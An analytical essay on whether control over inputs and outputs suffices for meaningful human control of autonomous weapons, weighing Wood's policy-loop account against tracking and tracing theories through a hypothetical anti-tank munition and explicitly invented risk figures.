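# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: is control over inputs and outputs enough?

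## Autonomous weapons, human control and the things that can be controlled

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is an anti-tank munition that soldiers launch towards an area where they expect enemy armour. It searches the area with millimetre-wave radar and acoustic and seismic sensors, and it attacks whatever matches the profile of a tank and has a powerful engine, without a person looking at the target first.

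Many states and campaigners want weapons of this kind to remain under meaningful human control. They mean that people, not machines, should govern the use of force, and that their control should be substantive, so pressing a button when a machine prompts them would not count. States have discussed this for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members negotiate by consensus. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

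The munition comes from Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) and is a composite of two real weapons, the Brimstone missile and the BAT submunition. Wood stipulates that it can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm machine. It will do well on ground with few bulldozers, but using it near a working construction site would probably be unacceptable. A commander who knows about this weakness can keep the munition out of farming country, or launch it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their vehicles but enemy tanks may still be in the field.

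The definition depends on what the weapon does without a person, not on how sophisticated it is. Wood follows the United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross in looking only at the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. A purely mechanical device can therefore qualify, while a system that makes heavy use of artificial intelligence may not. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts, similarly covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It includes systems for which a human operator has set the parameters of the target. This matters for the anti-tank munition because soldiers decide that it should look for tanks, but its own processing determines which object on the ground counts as one. The experts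 have since replaced the draft with a final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's statement to a United Nations committee.

Military writers sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking targets. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can override a machine that otherwise attacks by itself. A weapon is off the loop if nobody can intervene after launch, as with the anti-tank munition. Adding a radio link and an abort command to the munition would put a human on the loop. If it had to wait for consent before each strike, a human would be in the loop and it would no longer be an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

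Weapons with a human on the loop are already common. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had such systems to defend ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Operators set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off, but they do not press a button for each target.

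A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, although news reports often mention the two together. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a person always controls the drone's use of weapons. The pilot may be on another continent and the aircraft may hold its own altitude, but the drone still falls outside the definition because a person picks the target and fires. The same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon if its software did both.

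### Where the phrase came from

Richard Moyes, of the British NGO Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in a 2013 commentary on the United Kingdom's policy on autonomous weapons. He wanted it to apply to "individual attacks". Horowitz and Scharre summarise the commentary's three requirements. Those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a given object is a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

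*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later briefing paper that Roff and Moyes wrote for CCW delegates in 2016, gives the reasoning most plainly. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer signals, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

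The second premise explains why specifying a person's position relative to the loop is not enough. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon somewhere. This person is in the loop, since nothing fires without the button, but has no meaningful control. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the advantage of the phrase "meaningful human control" in similar terms: it draws attention to the quality of the control and implies that particular people answer for each attack. The phrase does not settle the much harder question of whether a weapon off the loop can be under meaningful control.

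Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" as a sign that states have yet to agree on what form of control is necessary. They also list the question of what humans should have control over, which turns out to be awkward for negotiators. UNIDIR had already posed this question as a blank to fill in. Article 36 specified "individual attacks", but others used the phrase without that ending, so it could equally mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions.

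The CCW experts later replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older phrase too politicised, and he does not see the change as a rejection of the underlying idea. In September 2025, delegates were debating what the new phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The final report shortened the phrase to "control and human judgment", and Türkiye stated for the record at a United Nations meeting that these words create no standard beyond the existing law of armed conflict. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists states' attachment to meaningful human control among the main reasons the talks had stalled.

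### What there is to control

In 2023 the philosopher Scott Robbins examined each word of the phrase "meaningful human control". His aim was to list the ways in which people can fail to be in control of a machine, not to find the phrase's true meaning. He found that each of the three words can be read in several ways.

In "meaningful human control", "meaningful" may describe the human, in which case the person in control must be suitable for the task. An intelligent adult without medical training, for example, would not be suitable to control software that reads X-rays. "Meaningful" may instead describe the control, which is what Roff and Moyes have in mind, and Robbins adds two ways such control can fail to be meaningful. The person may be too slow. Drivers of partly automated cars need 8 to 15 seconds on average to regain awareness of their situation after a cue to take over, which is longer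 than an emergency on the road lasts. The person may also lack the necessary knowledge, like the analyst who had to review a traveller flagged by an algorithm as a security threat without knowing why it had flagged him. A third reading, less relevant to weapons, treats "the meaningful" as a noun, so that people want to keep control over what counts as good or valuable in life.

"Human" may describe the style of control, in which case a machine could exercise it by responding to human moral reasons, a condition other philosophers call tracking. More often it says who is in control, and Robbins finds four candidates: the designer, the operator, the subject and the government. For the anti-tank munition, these are the engineers who chose its sensors, the soldiers who launch it, anyone who happens to be within its search area, and the state that buys or forbids it. People tend to forget the subject.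 Robbins describes cycling through a city and looking drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him, which does not work with a self-driving car. A farmer on a tractor in the munition's search area could not make eye contact with it either.

The object of control can be the data a system learned from, the inputs it receives in use, or its outputs. It can also be the contexts in which people allow the system to operate, much as they keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Most broadly, Robbins includes the integration of AI into society and people's control over how they live.

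He finds the debate on weapons narrow compared with this list. It mostly assumes that "meaningful" describes the control, that the human is the operator, and that the weapon's outputs are what is controlled. His example is an account by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who give the human three tasks: to prevent harm when the weapon malfunctions, to be accountable for breaches of international law, and to ensure that people make the decisions that affect life, body and property.

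This seems right as a description of where the emphasis falls, but it needs some qualification. Article 36, in a 2020 leaflet that Robbins himself quotes, would oblige users to control location, duration and target specification, which are inputs to an attack. Roff and Moyes also want control to begin well before an operator is involved, in design, acquisition and training. They recall the scientists who called on states to renounce nuclear weapons in 1955 and the biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. But in their scheme, control at these earlier stages is needed because attacks must be controlled. More recently, *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that people can exert control over AI-enabled weapons in various ways and that workable policy still needs a careful taxonomy of them.

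### Three questions about one munition

For a particular weapon, much of Robbins's list reduces to three questions: how does the weapon work internally, what will it do if soldiers use it here, and how does having it available change what people choose? These questions are easy to confuse because they all seem to ask whether people understand the weapon.

An engineer can use a test range to find out how the munition works internally, without knowing where it will fly. This includes how it combines a radar return with engine noise and ground vibration, how close a match has to be before it attacks, and which other machines produce a similar match.

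A weapon's effects depend on where it is used. UNIDIR separates the predictability of a system's actions from the predictability of their results, because an action the designer expected can still have a surprising result in a particular environment. An anti-tank munition behaves the same way over an empty plain and over a quarry, but over the quarry it may kill a bulldozer driver without malfunctioning. Even perfect knowledge of how the munition works would not prevent this, though telephoning the quarry beforehand might.

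Inputs are what people set or allow in before and during use. For the munition, they include the tank profile, the boundaries of the search area, the time after which it shuts down, the size of its warhead and the sensor data it acts on. Nobody writes the sensor data in advance, but whoever chooses the place and time of use strongly influences what the sensors will detect. Outputs are the engagements the weapon carries out and their direct effects. The result could be a destroyed tank and its dead crew, a destroyed bulldozer, or nothing if no object matches the profile.

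People control inputs largely to control outputs, and they did so before computers existed. UNIDIR cites the 1907 Hague Convention, which limited how long an unanchored sea mine could stay active. UNIDIR also doubts that such limits always hold in practice, since armies have often used weapons in settings they were not designed for.

The remaining question is about the option set, the actions open to a person, a group or a state in a situation. Suppose a commander learns of a tank column gathering behind a ridge. Without the munition, she can send aircraft and risk their crews, fire artillery at a position she knows only roughly, wait, or withdraw. With it, she can also attack at once without risking any of her own people. She still has the older options, but they now compare differently. Sending the aircraft may look reckless, and waiting may be harder to justify to her superiors. The enemy's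 options change too, since he might scatter his tanks or park them beside farm machinery. The munition may also change the options of a government deciding whether to send troops at all.

The change in the commander's options can be for the better. If the munition replaces an artillery barrage on a village, the villagers benefit. The commander has a different set of options even if the munition stays in its crate and produces no outputs.

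Article 36's original requirements came close to this point by including information on longer-term effects, but these were the effects of an attack in its context, not the effects of having the weapon available. Robbins's broadest readings come closer, since he includes a technology's place in society among the things people might want to control. He leaves it to later work to determine which readings apply to which systems. Opinions divide on this question for autonomous weapons, because a person can accept everything above about the commander's choices and still deny that those choices have anything to do with control over the munition.

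## The case that control over inputs and outputs is enough

Even if the commander's wider choices have nothing to do with control, we still need an account of what control over the munition consists of. Wood argues that people control an off-the-loop weapon through what they decide before launch: which weapon to use, where and when it may operate, and what it may attack. If they know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do within those limits, it is in his view under meaningful human control, even though nobody can call it back.

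Wood's claim is only about control. He rejects the objection that off-the-loop weapons are unacceptable because nobody controls them. He does not offer this as a case for building them, and he accepts that other ethical or legal principles may count against some of them.

### What a stricter rule would forbid

Human Rights Watch, another NGO, shares Article 36's demand for human control over "individual attacks". Wood calls this a ban in disguise, because no autonomous weapon could satisfy a rule that a person must take part in every attack.

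He adds that weapons hardly anyone objects to would break the rule. Anti-missile systems, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at a tank, often work without a human in or on the loop. Some defensive cyber tools are useful only if they act without human oversight. Even munitions that scatter many small warheads could break the rule, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads disperse. Wood also points out that "attack" in the law of armed conflict can mean a larger concerted effort, so one human decision may properly cover many strikes.

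The charge of disguise is only partly fair. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee the control it wanted, and Wood acknowledges that these groups also campaign openly for a ban. His missile-defence example is a strong objection to a rule that a person must approve each engagement, but a weaker one to a rule that a person must watch and be able to intervene, since operators supervise the defences that Horowitz and Scharre counted. States could also exempt weapons that fire only at incoming munitions.

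Part of the argument still holds. Anyone who accepts a missile defence that fires faster than its operator can react has accepted that people can control a weapon through rules they set in advance, at least for some targets. Wood makes this point with two terms from Sean Welsh. People define the weapon's rules in the "policy loop", and the weapon carries them out in the "firing loop". Wood thinks meaningful control belongs in the policy loop. He can even quote Heather Roff, one of the weapons' firmest critics, who wrote in 2024 that meaningful human control was never about direct physical control but about processes and rules that humans create and govern. The remaining dispute is whether good rules are enough when no human is in the firing loop.

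### Narrowing what the weapon can do

The crudest limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without cameras for visible light cannot pick out people by race. A weapon programmed to deactivate an hour after launch will not attack anything after that unless it malfunctions. Wood starts with limits like these because they hold no matter how badly the targeting software performs.

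Limits on where and when a weapon is used change what it can encounter without changing the weapon itself. For example, the anti-tank munition could be kept out of farming country or launched only at night. Wood compares such limits to the decision a soldier makes before throwing a grenade into a building. The grenade cannot discriminate between targets, so the soldier must decide beforehand whether using one there is acceptable.

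Targeting parameters then let users specify quite precisely which objects within reach the weapon will attack. A tank crossing soft ground may produce hardly any vibration, so a munition that needs a match from every sensor may never attack it, and users may sensibly switch the seismic sensor off. Where tanks and bulldozers are likely to be in the same area, users can instead require a match from radar, microphones, ground sensors and a camera. They can also raise the confidence the software needs to attack, give some sensors priority over others, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. They can run several recognition programs at once, each able to block an attack if it fails to identify the target.

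The argument is strong largely because these layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. The munition cannot reliably distinguish a tank from a bulldozer, but this does not matter in an area without bulldozers. Wood notes that people already rely on this kind of control when they lay anti-tank mines, launch fire-and-forget missiles or fire long-range artillery. Nobody can steer the shell after it is fired, yet we do not usually conclude that the gunners had no control over it. But Wood says the precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow.

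### A worked example

Wood gives no figures, but simple arithmetic shows how much the limits of place and time can achieve:

Expected wrongful attacks per mission = civilian look-alike vehicles per km² × search area in km² × chance that the munition misidentifies one as a tank

Suppose a commander launches the weapon by day over 20 km² of farmland with 0.3 look-alike vehicles per km², and the chance of misidentifying each one is 0.1. The area contains 6 look-alikes on average, so she should expect 0.6 wrongful attacks. If the look-alikes turn up independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 45%.

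Now suppose she waits until night, when the density falls to 0.02, and cuts the search area to 5 km². The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.01, or about one per hundred such missions.

The figure has fallen by a factor of sixty without any improvement to the munition: a factor of four comes from the smaller area and a factor of fifteen from the lower density. Getting the same reduction by day through better recognition alone would require cutting the chance of misidentification from one in ten to one in six hundred. The factor of sixty also stays the same however poor the recognition is. If the munition mistook every bulldozer it met for a tank, the expected numbers would be 6 by day and 0.1 at night. Wood can therefore concede that the munition is bad at telling the two apart without weakening the argument.

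All these numbers are invented, and "wrongful" means only that the munition hits a civilian vehicle by mistake. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that such a mistake need not make the attack unlawful. Destroying the enemy's armour may be critical, the munition may be the most discriminate weapon available for the task, and the risk to civilians may be proportionate to the military advantage. The figure is per mission, so the total depends on how many missions people fly.

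### Extending the will and offloading it

Limiting a weapon's behaviour is not obviously the same as controlling it. Wood connects the two by distinguishing "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems. A system extends a person's will when she has decided what she wants done and uses the machine to do it. His example is a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a certain grid square and sends an autonomous weapon to do so. The weapon hits each vehicle because she wanted armoured vehicles in that square destroyed.

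If the weapon hits a bulldozer instead, Wood still counts it as under her control, provided she knew this could happen. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. If civilians die, the soldier still controlled the grenade, even though he did not control the outcome. People hardly ever have full control over the outcomes of their actions.

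Wood requires the person who launches the weapon to also be competent. They must be able to reasonably foresee the weapon's effects and know how to set constraints that narrow the possibilities. A commander who had never heard about the munition's trouble with bulldozers would not meet this condition.

A will-offloading system leads people to hand their judgement over to it. Wood's main example is the decision-support system, software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve. An analyst may be in the loop and approve every strike, but if she has come to trust the recommendations more than her own judgement, she no longer controls anything. Wood attributes much of this to the order of events. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement before launching the weapon, whereas the analyst starts after the software has produced its answer, which influences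 everything she then considers. Wood accepts that better design and training can prevent this.

If he is right, a munition nobody can recall may be under better control than software that cannot fire anything. But the distinction depends more on what users do than on the kind of machine. A commander can offload her judgement onto a munition too, by accepting whatever search area her planning software suggests, or by launching it over poorly scouted ground and trusting it to pick out the right vehicles. Wood seems to accept this, since he says any system that people defer to in this way becomes will-offloading, and he calls his treatment of the distinction "a brief first look". So to tell whether a munition extends anyone's will, one would have to know how carefully its users planned the mission, which its specifications don't show.

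### Envelopes and glass boxes

On Wood's account, users need to know what the weapon will do, but not how its software reaches each result. Two older proposals develop this idea further for AI in general.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, thought it was often a mistake to demand that machine-learning systems explain their decisions, since many of these systems are useful precisely because they do not reason as people do. In his view, if software is better than dermatologists at classifying photographs of moles as malignant or not, its inability to give reasons is not a problem.

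People should instead know the machine's training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. With this knowledge they can build an "envelope" around it. The term comes from robotics, where it means the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi illustrates the idea with the dishwasher, which works because engineers built a closed box around a simple mechanism. A humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink would constantly face situations nobody had planned for.

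Training data is on the list because it shows where a system is likely to fail. Mole classifiers trained mostly on fair skin, for example, did poorly on darker skin. Users of the anti-tank munition would want to know whether the engineers had recorded tractors from the region where it would be used or only from their own country. The munition's function is to destroy tanks, and its boundaries are the search area, the time limit, and whatever may turn up within them.

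Robbins also requires the outputs to be harmless when people cannot foresee the inputs. AlphaGo could receive live camera feeds from all over the world and still produce nothing worse than a legal move in Go. Driverless cars failed his test in 2019, because almost anything can appear on a road and a car's outputs can kill. A munition's outputs are meant to kill, so by this rule its users must be able to foresee what it will encounter. They can perhaps do so over open desert, but most inhabited country is more like the road, and the enemy is also trying to make the envelope fail.

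Envelopes can also burden other people. Robbins, following Floridi, worries that people will have to adapt their lives to suit machines. An army could make the night mission safer by imposing a curfew on farmers. The munition's error rate would then be very low, but the farmers would lose their harvest.

The second proposal adds a way of checking that a system stays within its limits. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) translate a moral value step by step into requirements on inputs and outputs. Each step takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". They then use formal verification, simulation or monitoring to check whether the system meets these requirements. Monitoring requires no access to the system's inner workings.

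Their example is software that decides on mortgages. To protect privacy, a bank could limit the software's inputs to information that customers already give the tax agency. To be fair, it could place a requirement on outputs, that the software never refuse a loan as unaffordable when the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. They care that everyone can see and dispute how the bank has interpreted fairness, and they do not defend these particular norms.

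For the munition, the value might be sparing civilians. The norm could be that the munition counts as sparing them if it attacks only in a particular valley, between one and four in the morning, and only what three sensors match to a tank. A simple program could check the munition's position, the time and the sensor matches against these requirements, and keep the warhead unarmed if any requirement was not met. Wood's parameters would then be explicit enough for a lawyer or another officer to examine before the mission.

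However, the program can check only what it can measure. It can confirm that three sensors matched, but not that the object was a tank, since the sensors are its only source of information about the object. If all three wrongly match a bulldozer, the munition meets every requirement and still kills the driver. People decided earlier that attacking on three matches counts as sparing civilians, and the program's checks protect civilians only if that judgement was right.

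Aler Tubella and colleagues give an example of such a judgement going out of date. A norm that caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works well in ordinary times. With the rate at 4%, the cap is 6%. But if the rate falls to zero, so does the cap, and mortgage lenders would have to charge no interest. Setting the cap two percentage points above the rate avoids the problem, but they think this might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

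An explicit structure can also make people more likely to trust its mistakes. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes this point about a different framework, also called Glassbox, which adds a layer of explicit probabilistic reasoning to a language model. Because people can audit the reasoning, institutions may trust it more than the model's bare output, so an error in how people specified the reasoning can do more damage. Similarly, an officer who sees that the munition has passed every check may be less inclined to ask who chose the checks.

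### When the estimate is wrong

The night mission's figure of 0.01 depends on advance estimates of density and the chance of misidentification. The table shows what happens when those estimates are wrong and the commander does not know it.

| What happens over the 5 km² | Look-alikes per km² | Chance of misidentification | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night goes as planned | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
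| Farmers work through the night | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| The enemy makes farm vehicles resemble tanks | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 |

In the second row, farmers are bringing in the harvest before it rains, and the risk is fifteen times what the commander believes, even though she followed her plan and the munition worked as intended. An average can also hide how the harm is distributed across missions. If villagers flee at night in a convoy of tractors, most missions will encounter no one, but a single mission may encounter the whole convoy.

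In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood responds to this kind of worry by arguing that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest will jam more often in a sandy desert, and a sandstorm can make a reliable system unreliable within the hour. A trained marine who keeps the sand out of his rifle will get better results from it than a novice would. So we should ask how reliable a weapon is for a given task, place and user.

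This seems right, and it is a good reason not to condemn a weapon because of one laboratory figure. But it also means that estimates become outdated quickly, and while the marine can clear his rifle during the fight, the munition's crew can't fix it after launch. The natural remedy is to attack very soon after the last look at the ground, but that gives up some of the advantage of a weapon that can search for an hour by itself.

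Deliberate interference is harder to allow for, because the enemy will look for whichever estimate is weakest. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that poisoned data, adversarial inputs and electronic warfare can turn reliance on autonomy into a "targetable vulnerability". In the third row of the table, the enemy has worked out how the munition identifies tanks and fitted farm vehicles with radar reflectors and noisier engines. The number of vehicles is unchanged, but the munition now classifies nearly all of them as tanks.

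Wood says that a weapon's reliability will depend partly on how quickly its crew can counter attempts to jam it or break its communications. This is more convincing for a weapon with a radio link than for a munition that no one can communicate with.

Another of his replies concerns anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. He says that a missile launched where there are civilian transmitters will "predictably misbehave", and that the user is at fault. This argument holds as long as the user can find out what is transmitting, but it is not much help if the enemy switches on a decoy beside a hospital while the missile is in the air.

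Systems that learn in use would undermine the calculation, since the chance of misidentification would no longer be the one engineers had measured. Wood's argument assumes that humans have ultimate control over the programs a weapon runs. He says this rules out systems that can learn in the field, which probably should not be deployed at all. The exclusion is consistent with the rest of his view, and it limits his defence of off-the-loop weapons to those whose software stays fixed during a mission. By the same reasoning, if engineers retrain the munition between missions, its users need new estimates before they launch it again.

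It is less clear what Wood should say about control when a mission's estimates turn out badly wrong. Near the end of his article he writes that people still control even potentially unpredictable systems, and that unpredictability points more to a possible failure to distinguish civilians from combatants than to a lack of control. This does not fit easily with his earlier claim that the key to control is competence, which he explains in terms of being able to reasonably foresee what the weapon will bring about. If a commander could not have foreseen that the munition would attack a column of tractors, Wood's own test gives some reason to doubt that she controlled that attack.

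The law may well excuse her because, as Wood explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, it judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. But being excused doesn't show that she had control, since a person can be blameless for something precisely because it was outside her control. The case that control over inputs and outputs is enough is therefore strongest where someone can check the estimates shortly before launch and little can change afterwards. It is close to its strongest for attacks on tanks in thinly populated country and close to its weakest for attacks on fighters without uniforms in a town.

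### The assumption of good faith

Wood explicitly assumes that users act in good faith. He supposes that the researchers, companies and states behind these weapons are at least trying to obey the law, including the duty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. He argues that if we assume people act in bad faith, we assume that no rules will matter to them, so there is little point in discussing meaningful human control.

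It is reasonable to set aside a commander who wants to kill farmers on these grounds, since no definition of control would stop her and a person watching a screen could be just as malicious. But this is a weaker reason to set aside everyone else who might set the limits badly. Many rules exist mainly for people who are tired, hurried or inclined to believe the convenient estimate.

Robbins writes that envelopment, his own proposal, "is not enough on its own", partly because people can know everything on his list about a machine and still give it a function it should never have, and partly because this knowledge does not cover the subtler ways a technology changes a society.

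Good faith matters more for an off-the-loop weapon than for most others, because all the control comes before launch. Suppose our commander is honest but short of time, and she extends the search area from 5 km² back to 20 km² to avoid missing the tanks. Even if her estimate of the density is right, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If she also launches at dusk, when some of the farmers are still out and the density is 0.15, the expected number rises to 0.3. She has acted in good faith throughout, but nobody can correct her decisions after launch.

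## The case that control requires human reasons and understanding

If farmers drive into the search area after launch, the commander has a very good reason to call the munition off, but that reason can no longer affect what it does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat this as a loss of control. They argue that people have meaningful control over a machine only if its behaviour responds to human moral reasons ("tracking") and leads back to someone who understands the machine ("tracing"). A weapon can fail either condition while staying within every limit its users set.

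### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory of free will. In 1998 the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argued that a person must have "guidance control" over an everyday action to be responsible for it. The process that leads to her decision must be her own, and it must respond moderately well to reasons, so that in a fairly wide range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would make her do so.

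A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and agree that he should go, yet stay indoors out of fear. His own mind produces this behaviour, but it does not respond well enough to his reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond smoothly to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. By contrast, a woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the process, because she knows that the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result.

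Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists: they think people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. This view suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven because it does not base responsibility on a special human power that disappears whenever someone delegates a decision. They can treat a weapon as part of the process through which a person acts, and ask whether the person and the weapon together respond to reasons and whether the process is the person's own.

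### The crew that surrenders

They define responsiveness using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win. You fetch a coffee, come back to see him serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he is the champion. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and he wins this one too. Your belief was true and well founded, but you did not know he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

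Tracking applies this test to a weapon by requiring it to register any difference in the morally relevant facts and to behave differently if the relevant human reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have misclassified a husky standing in snow.

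Now suppose the commander launches the anti-tank munition at night over the 5 km² she has scouted, when no farm vehicles are about. The munition finds an enemy tank stopped with its engine running and its lights on. The crew are standing on the hull with their hands up. The radar return and engine noise match the profile, so the munition attacks and kills the crew.

The weapon destroyed a tank, as the commander had asked, at a place and time within the limits she had set. But the crew were surrendering, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender. She would have stopped the attack if she could, though the tank might still have been a lawful target if the crew had abandoned it. The munition identified the tank correctly, rather than mistaking one vehicle for another as it does with bulldozers, but it had no means of detecting the surrender.

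Someone who thinks control over inputs and outputs is enough can reply that surrendering crews are one more kind of wrongful attack to count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the munition finds four tanks per mission and that one crew in 200 is surrendering when the munition arrives. The commander should then expect 0.02 such attacks per mission, twice the 0.01 she expected from farm vehicles. She could lower the figure by restricting the munition to moving vehicles, since a crew that wants to surrender will usually stop.

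Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this. They ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability, not perfection. They also think people can secure tracking by changing a machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars cannot cope with cyclists. Keeping the munition away from farms works the same way.

But a count of wrongful attacks is an imperfect measure of tracking, because tracking depends on what the munition would do in other circumstances. Tracking can be missing even on a mission where nobody surrenders and nothing goes wrong. The rule about moving vehicles also resembles the classifier's use of snow, in that it protects surrendering crews only while they behave as expected. It would not protect a crew that drove slowly towards the commander's lines with a white flag on the aerial.

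Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, doubts that better engineering can fix this. He argues that machines cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons, so programmers can only give them non-moral stand-ins, such as an instruction to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to anyone else. He expects no robust correlation between stand-ins like these and the moral properties they are meant to represent. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override.

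Miller is probably right that the munition will never understand what surrender is, but its behaviour might still match a conscientious commander's reasons closely enough for a particular task. Crude proxies may work well over an empty desert, against a column that is advancing and firing. His argument is much stronger in a town, where the difference between a fighter and a frightened man with a rifle may depend on things no sensor measures.

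### Engineers who knew and soldiers who did not

Tracing starts from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when he crashes but is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines that many people design, build and use. They require at least one of these people to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and "the possible effects in the world" of its use. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

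The munition could fail this condition without harming any civilians. Suppose its engineers know that it confuses bulldozers with tanks, but they assume that the army will decide where it is safe to use. The soldiers accept responsibility for the launch, but they learned in training only that the munition recognises tanks. They launch it beside a quarry that happens to be closed for a holiday, and it destroys three tanks and nothing else. The outputs are faultless, but nobody both understood the weapon's limits and expected to answer for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case with this structure and conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

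Wood would also condemn this launch, since he requires users to be competent enough to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. He is stricter in one respect, because he asks for competence in the person who launches, whereas tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. Read literally, tracing might be satisfied even if the soldiers know nothing, as long as a well-informed engineer expects to take the blame. The requirement to understand effects in the world partly prevents this, because an engineer who has never heard of the quarry can hardly understand the effects of using the munition there.

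Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. He says the account is deliberately vague about this so that people can adapt it to different settings. On familiar ground, a commander who knows that the munition confuses bulldozers with tanks gains little from learning how it combines its sensor readings. In a new region, though, only someone who knows why it confuses them can say whether it will also attack a combine harvester.

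The engineers and soldiers might satisfy tracing together, since between them they have the required knowledge and willingness to take responsibility. Miller's theory of joint responsibility might support this. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone video and confirm it, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is individually responsible for the killing, jointly with the others, because each does their part believing that together they will achieve an end they share.

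This fits a crew whose members tell one another what they know. It fits the quarry case less well, because sharing out the blame afterwards would not have told the soldiers about bulldozers. Miller's remarks on institutions are more useful here, because he points out that organisations can redesign roles to create responsibilities nobody had before. An army could require one officer to read the engineers' test reports and refuse launches near construction sites. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to work in this forward-looking way. They ask for people "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, not merely someone to blame.

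### Three tasks for a person

Another way to define what control requires is to identify the tasks the human must perform. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that people of very different opinions agree that all weapons should remain under human control. Robbins finds three tasks for the human in their account: stopping malfunctions, answering for breaches of the law, and making decisions about life, body and property.

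Tracing covers accountability fairly well, but neither tracing nor tracking guarantees that anyone can stop a malfunction. If the munition's clock fails and it keeps searching after its hour is up, even a fully informed commander cannot stop it, and the search will end only when it runs out of fuel. This is an argument for a radio link, or at least a second mechanism that disarms the warhead.

Precautions are less help with the last task, because it concerns who decides rather than how well things turn out. The commander decided that tanks in her search area should be destroyed, but it is unclear whether anyone decided to kill the men standing on the hull. Wood could say that the commander did, since her decision covered every armoured vehicle there, and that a gunner shelling a distant column does not decide about each crew either. This is hard to deny as a description of how armies have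 long fought.

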